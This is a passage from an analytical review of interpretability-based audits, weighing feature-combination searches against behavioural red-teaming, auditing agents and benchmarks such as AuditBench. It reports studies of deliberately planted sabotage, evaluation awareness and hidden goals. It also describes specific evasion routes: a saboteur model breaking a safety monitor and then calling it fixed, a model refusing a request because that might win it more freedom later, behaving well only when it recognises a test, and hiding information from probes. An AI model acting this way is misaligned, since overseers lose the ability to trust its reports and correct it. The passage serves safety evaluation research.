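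One commenter objected to the change of direction, arguing that important discoveries often come from curiosity and have uses nobody could have predicted. The negative results are also narrower than the change might suggest. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that no single failure is strong evidence, because the task may have suited SAEs badly. They were concerned instead that clear successes were so hard to find, given how much effort the field had put into SAEs.

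### Imperfect features as a source of hypotheses

The same project also produced the best argument for keeping SAEs. While looking for latents that separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team found that one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. This led them to check the data, where they saw that the harmless set contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, so the linear probes also benefited from the SAEs. The team suspects that it could have found these problems in other ways, and Kantamneni and Engels did find such patterns without SAEs.

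The question-mark latent didn't have to be complete, precise or even correctly labelled to be useful, because the researchers could confirm the problem by reading the prompts. In a companion to the post on its new approach, Google DeepMind says interpretability is good at qualitative insight but "weak at being complete or precise", and lists SAEs among the methods for generating hypotheses. It favours gathering evidence about one suspicious incident over trying to prove that a whole model is safe. Searching for combinations of features fits that approach fairly well, since each hit is a hypothesis about one input.

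This defence only works if the evaluator has another way to check the hypothesis. Suppose a search finds a coding task on which "being tested" and "withholding information" are both active and the model's program fails. The evaluator can remove the signs of a test from the prompt and run the model again. If the program now works in most runs, the evidence for sandbagging no longer depends on the labels. When the output looks harmless with or without those signs, the evaluator may have no similar comparison to make and has to rely on experiments with the features themselves. Wrong labels do the most harm in those cases, which are also the ones the proposal was meant to catch.

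If 1 hit in 20 is real and each hit takes an hour to investigate, an evaluator spends an average of 20 hours per real hit. That may be acceptable for a frontier model before its release, but it rules out running the search on thousands of poorly tested feature pairs.

### Probes and verbalizable representations

Probes avoid some of these faults. They don't use a dictionary, so they don't depend on its size and have no reconstruction error. They also take little extra compute, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Graham and colleagues' backdoor experiment suggests that probes can be good search targets.

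However, the accuracy of a probe's label depends on the examples used to train it. If the DeepMind team had not corrected its data, its probe could have learned to treat question marks as a sign of harmlessness, and testing it on similar data would not have revealed the mistake. Evaluators should therefore test probes with inserted words and paraphrases, as Ma and colleagues did with latents. The near-perfect score on harmful intent also depended on thousands of labelled prompts. Researchers have few such examples for strategic deception, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued, and none for a concern nobody has thought of.

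Using two probes together brings back the problem of overlapping directions, in which each probe's reading includes part of the other's concept. The training data can also cause overlap. If most examples of withholding information come from tests, the "withholding" probe will partly detect tests, and the two probes will activate together far more often than the concepts occur together. To prevent this, the evaluator needs training examples of all four cases: tests with and without withholding, and ordinary conversations with and without it.

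An evaluator could also use SAEs and probes together. They could use SAE latents to find concepts that may matter in some suspicious transcripts, collect labelled examples of those concepts, train probes on them, and then search with the probes. The evaluator would still need to find good examples, but the search would not depend on one latent's label and sensitivity.

Another option is to use verbalizable representations, which are internal representations that a model can put into words (Gurnee et al., July 2026). If the description comes from the model, nobody has to guess a label from a list of passages, which is where many errors in SAE labels begin. But the model's description can also be wrong or incomplete, so it needs the same tests with paraphrases, counterexamples and steering. A search limited to these representations would also miss anything that affects the model's behaviour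 but that the model can't put into words.

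## What a hit or an empty search shows about the model

Even if the labels are right and the dictionary is stable, the evaluator still has to decide how to interpret each search result. A hit shows that at least one text activates the chosen features together. Whether that matters depends on how the model uses the features and how often such texts occur. If the search returns nothing, either no such text exists or the search missed it.

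### How many hits are real

Suppose an evaluator searches for 10,000 combinations, of which 10 are truly concerning. The search finds a hit for 80 per cent of the concerning combinations and 1 per cent of the others, where the features are unrelated or there is a harmless reason for the model to use them together.

| | Combinations | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 10 | 8 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | about 100 |

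Only 8 of the 108 hits, about 7 per cent, are real. There are 999 harmless combinations for every concerning one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false hits. Detecting all 10 concerning combinations would raise the share of real hits only to 9 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 44 per cent. A good shortlist could raise it by the same amount. If attribution narrowed the search to 500 combinations that included 5 of the concerning ones, the evaluator could expect 4 real hits and 5 false ones, but would never look for the other 5 concerning combinations.

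The false-alarm rate also depends on how many definitions of a hit the evaluator tries. Each definition involves choices such as the thresholds, the layers and the number of tokens in the window. If an evaluator tries 20 versions and reports a hit in any of them, each harmless combination has an 18 per cent chance of a false alarm, assuming the versions err independently. That would produce about 1,800 false hits instead of 100. To prevent this, the evaluator should write down the features and the exact rule before the search starts.

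A second search from new starting texts also helps. With the same error rates, and errors independent of those in the first search, about 6 real hits and 1 false one would survive, so 86 per cent would be real. But the innocent explanation for a false hit often applies in the second search too. For example, a model that keeps a password secret because its instructions say so will activate the same features on every similar text. If half of the 100 false hits recur in this way, only about 11 per cent of the surviving hits are real. The evaluator needs other tests to identify these recurring false hits.

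### Texts that only a search would produce

Searches produce accidental hits, texts that pass both thresholds without expressing either concept, more readily than ordinary text does. An EPO run scores 76,800 texts, 256 in each of 300 rounds. If 1 random text in 10,000 is an accidental hit, 76,800 random texts would contain about 8. EPO keeps the highest-scoring texts, so it will probably find more.

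Evaluators can check whether a hit is an accident of this kind by rewriting it in ordinary language. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did something similar with harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They had Grok-3 write 25 plain rewrites of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to trick the model, and estimated how likely each version was to get a harmful reply. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one rewrite, the estimate was 19 per cent. This was the highest of 25 estimates, so it may be somewhat too high, but differences of several orders of magnitude were common.

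Real behaviour can disappear when the wording changes, so an evaluator shouldn't discard a hit just because most rewrites of it fail. If 3 rewrites out of 25 are still hits, natural text can activate the combination, and those 3 are better examples than the original. If none of the 25 is a hit, the original may well depend on its odd wording, though up to 11 per cent of all such rewrites could still be hits (at 95 per cent confidence).

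A model's replies to the same prompt can also vary, which matters if the definition of a hit includes features active during the reply. When Angell and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B always choose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of 313 requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful reply. An evaluator should sample many replies to a suspicious prompt and report the share that are hits.

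### How often the combination occurs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that an optimiser can find cases too rare to come up in practice. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploring what rare events look like from estimating how rare they are. A search for feature combinations does only the first, so the evaluator has to measure frequency another way.

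The simplest way to estimate how often a combination of features occurs in ordinary use is to count it in a sample of conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a test in which a developer takes the openings of past conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and audits the results. The developer could also record the model's features on those replies. Assessors without private logs could start with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, although it doesn't represent a developer's real traffic. Counting doesn't work for very rare combinations, because one that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably be absent from a sample of 100,000.

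#### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to use prompts on which nothing bad happened. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability $p$ that the model would show a certain behaviour, even if it almost never did. They converted this to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ does. The score that only 1 prompt in $n$ exceeds then follows roughly a straight line,

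$$\psi(n) \approx \alpha + \beta \log n,$$

so they fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to a larger number of prompts.

They tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72 per cent of the time, and 34 per cent of forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

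These are good results for such small samples, but the conditions were favourable. A language model wrote all the prompts, the small and large sets came from the same source, and most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking different things.

An evaluator could apply the same extrapolation to features, scoring each text by the weaker activation divided by its threshold. Suppose the best of 100 ordinary texts typically scores 0.5 and the best of 1,000 scores 0.6. If the score keeps rising by 0.1 for every tenfold increase, it will reach 1, a hit, at about 10 million texts. A model that answers a billion queries a day would then produce about 100 hits a day. Jones and colleagues worked with output probabilities, so the evaluator would first have to check that activations follow such a line. The evaluator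 would also need the SAE's values from before its cut-off is applied.

#### Turning a search into an estimate

A search can also yield a frequency if the evaluator knows how strongly it favours each text. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used this method, called importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of text $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability under the search. Then

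$$\Pr(\text{hit in ordinary use}) = \text{average over } x \sim q \text{ of } \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a hit}].$$

If the search is a million times as likely as ordinary use to produce a certain hit, that hit counts as one millionth of a hit. If a fifth of the search's texts are hits of this kind, the estimated rate of such hits in ordinary use is 1 in 5 million.

Wu and Hilton estimated how often random text would make a small language model predict a particular token. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4 billion texts, and they chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, and one version of it chose token replacements in much the same way as GCG. EPO would need changes before an evaluator could use it like this, because it keeps the best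 text from each round, and the probability of it producing that text is hard to calculate. Wu and Hilton's stand-in for ordinary use was also artificial, since they drew every token independently, and their models had at most four layers.

Later methods estimate the probability of a rare event in steps. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) start with typical activations, keep those closest to producing the target token, generate similar ones and repeat. If 1 in 10 activations passes at each of six steps, the estimate is 1 in a million. This approach suits a search for feature combinations, because a hit is already defined by activations. However, the method samples from a mathematical approximation of the model's activations, which may include some that no text can produce. In tests on Wu and Hilton's models, it was usually more accurate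 than an earlier activation-based method. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it did better when the scoring penalised underestimates more heavily, as a safety evaluator might want.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, climb in the same way but vary the prompt. This requires only a model's inputs and outputs, so they could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured how often the models wrote far too much or repeated themselves, and some estimates took as few as 200 queries. Their prompts are strings of tokens chosen with the help of a second language model, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which model they used for this. They therefore offer the figures as a common standard for comparing models rather than as rates in real use. Any estimate for a feature combination needs a similar statement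 of which texts it applies to.

### Confirming a hit

Checks on a hit differ greatly in cost, so it makes sense to do them in this order:

1. Rewrite the text in ordinary language and count how many versions are still hits.
2. Delete one feature at a time while the model runs, then all of them together.
3. Repeat the deletions with random directions, removing an equal amount of activation.
4. Predict how the model's behaviour should differ in a new situation, and test the prediction.

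The deletions should show whether the model uses the features together, but the evaluator has to decide in advance what to measure. The choice is easy if the model fails a task. If the output looks harmless, the evaluator might measure how many relevant facts the answer contains, or how strongly a feature in a later layer activates. Detecting small effects requires many runs. With 100 runs in each condition, a fall in the failure rate from 60 to 35 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

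Steering experiments need random directions as a control because almost any disturbance can change a model's behaviour. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1–13 per cent, and that SAE features had a similar effect. An evaluator who steers with a "withholding information" feature and gets worse answers should therefore also try, say, 99 random directions of the same length. A feature with no special effect would worsen answers more than all 99 only 1 time in 100.

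A feature may have a larger effect than the random directions and still act through something other than its concept. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering one behaviour often changed many others, in tests of 67 behaviours in three models. For example, making a model more concise can also make it seem less expert. If deleting the "withholding information" feature adds facts to an answer, the deletion may only have made the model more talkative. The evaluator can check by counting facts per 100 words, or by seeing whether answers to unrelated questions also get longer.

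The behavioural test takes the most work, so it comes last, but it is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the labels. Suppose the evaluator suspects that a model leaves out facts when it recognises a test. The evaluator writes 200 new questions, puts signs of a test in half of them, and predicts more omissions in that half. If the model leaves out an important fact in 30 per cent of its answers to the questions with those signs and 10 per cent of its answers to the others, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

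A series of imperfect checks can be enough. In the earlier example of 8 real hits among about 100 false ones, three checks might each pass 80 per cent of real hits and 20 per cent of false ones.

| Checks passed | Real hits left | False hits left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 100.0 | 7% |
| 1 | 6.4 | 20.0 | 24% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 56% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 84% |

After all the checks, the evaluator can trust most of the remaining hits but has lost about half of the real ones. The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. Deletion and steering use the same feature direction, so an error in that direction could affect both, and the table overstates how much evidence the two checks provide together.

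Some hits will pass the first three checks, but the evaluator will find no change in the model's behaviour. The model may be using the features for something harmless, or the evaluator may not have found the situation in which it acts differently. There is no standard way to tell which explanation is right, but the evaluator can monitor for the combination while the model is in use.

### What an empty search rules out

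If an evaluator runs a model on 3,000 random prompts and none is a hit, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no hits is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5 per cent, so the evaluator can exclude higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. A model that receives a billion queries a day would produce a million hits a day at a rate of 0.1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one hit a day, the evaluator would need about 3 billion prompts without a hit.

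The limit applies to how often the two features are active together. If the pair catches only 49 per cent of the cases in which both concepts are present, the limit on how often the concepts occur together is about 0.2 per cent. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so a random sample of everyday requests provides little information about what happens when a model controls another company's computers.

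A failed search by an optimiser doesn't establish such a limit, because an optimiser doesn't sample texts at random and may have stopped because no single replacement improved the score. In tests on small models, Parulekar and Liu found that searches over text often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, although Wu and Hilton's 4 billion runs had shown that some texts do produce those tokens. Jones and colleagues add that an optimiser may change the wrong part of the input, for instance by rewriting the user's message when only the system prompt matters.

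Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any text into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody could feasibly find a text that produces a chosen result, yet the probability of getting that result is easy to estimate at 1 in $2^{256}$. An event that rare would not matter in practice, but a secret password creates a similar problem on a realistic scale. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random string of three tokens has a 1 in 125 trillion chance of matching a three-token password. EPO never found a password of that length in ContextBench, but anyone who knows the password can type it at any time, so a failed search and a tiny estimated frequency would both be falsely reassuring in this case.

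### Planted combinations

An evaluator can learn how much an empty search shows by testing the search on combinations that some input is known to activate. The evaluator can fine-tune copies of the model so that a known trigger activates a chosen combination, then have a team that doesn't know the trigger run the search. It takes less work to collect natural texts that already activate various combinations and see whether the search, starting from scratch, can find others that activate the same ones.

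Suppose the search finds 16 of 20 planted combinations. Its detection rate is then about 80 per cent, although with only 20 cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. If the evaluator thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model had a concerning combination of this kind, an empty search should lower that to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%.$$

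If the search had found only 1 of the 20, an empty result would lower the chance from 10 per cent to just 9.5.

Like the backdoors in the image classifier, planted combinations may be easier to find than real ones. The evaluator should therefore vary the difficulty, from combinations triggered by common words to those that need several rare tokens, and report the results for each level separately. A search that finds 10 of 10 easy cases and 0 of 10 hard ones has an average detection rate of 50 per cent, but that figure describes neither group. The evaluator should also search for combinations known to be harmless, to measure the false-alarm rate. Applying the arithmetic at the start of this section to a real model requires both rates.

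### Training against the flagged features

Developers who learn of a concerning combination can try to remove it by training the model to behave well on the texts that activate it, or by directly penalising the features whenever they activate together. Sharkey warned that a penalty may only move the information to where interpretability tools can't detect it. He considered it an open question whether better tools would avoid this, but thought that experiments could probably answer it.

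Suppose "withholding information" has a strength of 5 along the flagged direction. If training penalises that direction, the model may learn to stop withholding information, or it may learn to reduce the strength to 0.5 and put a strength of 5 along a perpendicular direction, from which later layers read the same information. The flagged reading falls by 90 per cent in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

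Experience with adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad outputs and train on them, somewhat supports the worry. Wu and Hilton cite work showing that the protection generally transfers poorly from one search method to another, so a model can pass the search its developers trained against but fail a different one. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training and rewards good behaviour despite the disturbance, provides evidence against the worry. Wu and Hilton note that it can work even when bad inputs are hard to find, and Sheshadri and others reported that it makes language models more robust to persistent harmful behaviours.

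These results concern training on behaviour rather than a penalty on named features. Still, they suggest that using hits as training examples is safer if the features' readings are kept out of the training target. If training doesn't reward lower readings, it doesn't push the model to move the information. Wu and Hilton also propose training models to lower the estimated probability of a bad output, which carries a similar risk because the training could exploit errors in the estimate.

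Developers can check for a false improvement by keeping some measurements out of training. For example, they could train two probes for "withholding information" on different examples, then use only one as a penalty when training the model. If that probe's reading falls by 90 per cent and the other's hardly changes, training has probably moved the information to where the first probe doesn't detect it. If both fall, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, since the two probes may have found nearly the same direction. The developers should then train a new probe on the new model. If it can still distinguish answers that withhold information from complete ones, the information is still there.

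Using a measurement to choose between models can make it less reliable, even if no model is trained on it. If a developer has 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest reading, that version may be safer, or its reading may be too low by chance. Measuring it again on a new set of texts would help show which is true. The evaluator should also repeat the planted-combination test on the released version, because a detection rate of 16 in 20 for an earlier version may not apply to it.

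## How it compares with behavioural red-teaming

To search for feature combinations, an evaluator has to choose the features, test their labels, and then investigate every hit. Behavioural red-teaming takes less preparation, and it has improved a good deal since Sharkey's 2024 proposal. For an evaluator with a fixed budget, the search is worth the extra work only if it reveals failures that the best behavioural methods miss.

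### Current behavioural methods

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and others automated red-teaming by having one language model write test questions, the target model answer them, and a classifier pick out the bad answers. They found tens of thousands of failures, including replies that leaked training data or gave out real phone numbers. Later methods often keep this arrangement and improve the model that writes the questions.

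Some attacker models now learn from their own successes. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one trained by self-play against a range of target models. Its developers compared it with human red-teamers and prompted frontier models on indirect prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. It also attacked a real agent without full knowledge of the underlying model, and achieved all three goals its developers had set. It is easy to check whether such an attack worked, because the agent either carries out the malicious instruction or doesn't.

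Other failures are harder to score. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out that most automated methods focus on content moderation and learn to get replies past a content-safety classifier. An attacker trained this way isn't rewarded for finding cases where a model politely gives a worse answer than it could, because the classifier doesn't count them as failures.

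Auditing agents search more widely. They are language models that hold long conversations with the target and follow up on anything odd. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source agent that develops a short seed instruction into a multi-turn scenario. Run with 111 seed instructions on 14 frontier models, it elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a related Anthropic agent that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel. It found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Because there were only ten cases, its true detection rate could be from about 35 to 93 per cent.

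### Abstractive red-teaming

A fixed list of test prompts is too short to catch rare failures, while an optimiser tends to find peculiar prompts that no user would send. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, avoid both problems by searching for categories of query, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They prepared and scored the categories as follows:

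1. They collected 1.4 million queries from public datasets and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each by ten attributes of its topic, tone, style and format.
2. They trained one small model to generate realistic categories from these attributes, and another to write queries that fit a given category.
3. For each of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", they trained a reward model to score how badly a reply violates it.
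4. To score a category $c$, they wrote $k = 16$ queries $x_i$ that fit it, collected the target's replies $y_i$, and averaged the reward model's scores $r$:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x_i, y_i).$$

Category-Level RL (CRL) and Query-Category Iteration (QCI) were the two methods tested for finding high-scoring categories. CRL uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator but not the query writer, so the queries remain natural. QCI keeps the five highest-scoring queries found so far and uses a strong language model to identify what they have in common, which becomes a new category. It then tries versions of that category with some attributes removed, along with random categories, and adds any higher-scoring queries to its list. Removing attributes helps to separate the ones that cause the violation from those that happened to be present.

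Each search could send up to 102,400 queries to the target. The baseline sent the same number, with 16 queries for each of 6,400 random categories. The table gives the average score of the best category for two of the four target models in the main comparison.

| Principle | Target | Random | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI supremacy | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| No AI supremacy | GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
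| No support for illegal acts | Llama 3.1 8B | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| No support for illegal acts | GPT-4.1 Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No religious discrimination | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| No religious discrimination | GPT-4.1 Mini | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both methods beat random sampling in every setting. CRL did better than QCI in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and principle, but QCI made faster progress with fewer queries.

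The scores are comparable only within one principle. The reward models were trained on pairs of replies, so a gap of $d$ points means the judge should call the higher-scoring reply worse with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. For illegal acts on Llama, CRL leads random sampling by 5.46 points, and for two replies that far apart the probability is 99.6 per cent. That is a large improvement, but there is no score at which a reply becomes a violation, so the table doesn't show how often the model breaks the principle.

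These results also include queries that ask for bad behaviour outright, and Rahn and colleagues say many of the violations looked like jailbreak attempts. For their most interesting examples, they added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to any query that asks for a violation too explicitly. With the filter on, they found that Claude Opus 4.1 often answered requests for "grey market" car businesses by suggesting felonies, such as staging accidents for insurance money. When asked for an essay on the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 described childhood memories of China as its own.

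Some of the failures depended on a combination of attributes. Rahn and colleagues report that Llama was far more likely to predict rule by AI when a question about the future of technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. So this method also searches for combinations, but of properties that anyone can read in the query. It also gives an estimate of how often violations occur. If 1 query in 100,000 fits a bad category and a third of the replies to those queries are violations, a model that answers a billion queries a day would produce about 3,300 violations a day.

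### Evidence, cost and realism

In behavioural red-teaming, the model's reply provides most of the evidence. When a feature search finds an input, evaluators also need to show that the feature labels are accurate, that the model uses the features together, and that this use is harmful. But the search could reveal something that no judge would notice in the reply, such as information the model represented internally but left out.

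Neither approach clearly needs less compute. One EPO run scores 76,800 texts, about three-quarters of Rahn and colleagues' budget for a whole search, but EPO only processes short texts, while abstractive red-teaming also has to generate and grade full replies. The approaches differ more in how much work an evaluator can reuse. Rahn and colleagues applied the same reward models to several target models. SAEs and probes are specific to one model, so each new model needs new ones, or at least a check that the old ones still work. An evaluator may also have thousands of feature combinations to test, compared with a dozen principles in behavioural red-teaming.

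A category search will miss a failure that depends on an exact string, such as a password, because a category describes many different queries. It will also miss anything its reward models can't recognise. A feature search may not find the password either, as the ContextBench experiments showed, though it might detect the password's internal effect once somebody types it. It will also miss behaviour that doesn't involve any of the chosen features.

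The two could be combined by changing what makes a category good. Let $a_i(x_j, y_j)$ be the highest activation of feature $i$ on the $j$-th query and its reply, and $\theta_i$ its threshold. The score would then be

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \min_i \frac{a_i(x_j, y_j)}{\theta_i}.$$

A category whose 16 queries average 1.1 would be much more informative than one garbled text that scores 3, because users could send queries like those in the category. Rahn and colleagues found that CRL reached higher averages when they trained it on the best score in each category instead of the average, and training on the best score might also help here. Nobody appears to have tried a category search that targets internal features.

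### What developers do before release

Anthropic runs a behavioural audit on new models before release, and has cited these audits as evidence that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage its work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far to trust them by running a lighter version on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but had not been trained to hide it. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made it return empty lists of the patterns it was supposed to detect, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

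An internal version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to classify the five models, and got all of them right. Petri's report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts were nearly always correct, but the evidence was lost when it combined them. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average rises by less than 0.08. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

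The method worked without access to activations, but Treutlein and colleagues make only a limited claim for it. The benign variants were more erratic than released Claude models. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on average scores alone, but subtle or concealed sabotage would have been harder to find.

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own alignment evaluations on each other's leading public models. In developers' published work, internal features supplement behavioural testing. In two cases, researchers examined features on inputs they already had: Anthropic read activations on transcripts of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI researchers used SAE attribution to explain misbehaviour they had observed.

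### Models that recognise a test

The clearest reason to examine a model's internal features is evaluation awareness, which means that the model recognises when it is being tested. A model that misbehaves only when it detects no test may pass any number of behavioural tests.

In one scenario, an employee claimed emergency authority and ordered one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models to deploy another AI system without approval. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, asked whether the request was a test, and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom later. It then looked up the claimed authority, found that it didn't exist, and refused. Anthropic would want the model to refuse, so only the written reasoning revealed the problem. If the model had made the same decision without writing out its reasons, features for "being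 tested" and "hidden goal" might have been the only sign of the problem.

A model would have to recognise tests very reliably to avoid detection in a large audit. Suppose it behaves well in the 95 per cent of tests it recognises and misbehaves in 20 per cent of the rest. In an audit of 2,100 transcripts, it would fail to recognise 105 as tests and misbehave in about 21 of those. That is only 1 per cent of the total, but enough for a careful reader to find. If it recognised 99.9 per cent of tests, the expected number of transcripts with misbehaviour would be 0.4, and the audit would probably find nothing.

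In the first case, internal readings could help the evaluator choose which transcripts to read. Reading the 105 transcripts with the lowest activation of a "being tested" feature would ideally raise the share of bad transcripts among those read from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, though a real feature would sort them less cleanly. In the second case, sorting would find almost nothing, so the evaluator would have to intervene on the model. Subtracting an evaluation-awareness direction, as in the earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes the model act more as it might outside a test. The failures are then visible in its behaviour, so the evaluator doesn't have to argue from the features alone.

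A high "being tested" reading is weak evidence by itself, since well-behaved models recognise tests too. Treutlein and colleagues say they still need to try their audit on saboteurs that recognise tests, so their result doesn't show how well the audit would work on such models.

### Auditing games and benchmarks

Researchers compare the approaches directly by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing who can find it. In a 2025 Anthropic game, human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The number of successful teams doesn't show which tools helped them succeed, and teams that already know the answer can't repeat the game.

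Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an investigator agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an example from a test model in which the agent used the model's features to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. Because the agent used both approaches, it isn't obvious which should get the credit.

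#### Secrets that a model won't tell

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Some gave hints about a secret word, some followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and some gave advice that assumed the user was a man or a woman. A small language model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret. In the harder of two tests, the auditor saw how the trained model responded to a direct attempt to extract the secret, plus the output of one extra technique.

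The most effective technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Having the model write the user's next message also worked. With methods like these, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 per cent of the time. The auditor guessed the secret word much less often, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English.

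The white-box methods included SAEs and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into predictions of the next token. The number of active latents was too large for the auditor to read, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the latent's average activation at the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often it is active in ordinary text. Using natural logarithms, a latent that averages 4 but is active on a tenth of all tokens scores 9.2. One that averages 2 and is active on a thousandth scores 13.8, so the rarer latent ranks higher.

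White-box methods usually helped the auditor, though less than prefilling did. As a control, the team extracted the same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned a secret. This mostly didn't help, so the benefit came from something specific to the trained model. However, in an earlier draft the white-box methods had done unrealistically well on the secret word, because the small, narrow training set had left traces of the secret throughout the activations. Much of that advantage disappeared after the team mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data.

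They also explain that reading activations often failed on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without thinking about the secret, which leaves nothing to detect. This is a good argument for searching over inputs, because an evaluator needs a text that makes the model use the information. In the easier test, ordinary requests did this, and the internals were more informative.

#### AuditBench

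Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and invented citations. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 documents that described the model behaving that way, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

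| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and batches of plain-text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of prefilled replies | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools are all black-box. In each, a second language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results to the agent. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. The agent never used plain-text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

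Much of the top result is due to how the researchers trained the models. Plain-text completion succeeded in over 80 per cent of runs on models trained with documents, probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour readily generates another. The gains were modest on models trained with example conversations, and mostly disappeared with the stricter training against confession. For the most difficult group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

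White-box tools varied in the same way. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they averaged 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 for chat alone. On models with the stricter training, they did 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone. SAEs helped little on any group. Steering towards honesty made results worse because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

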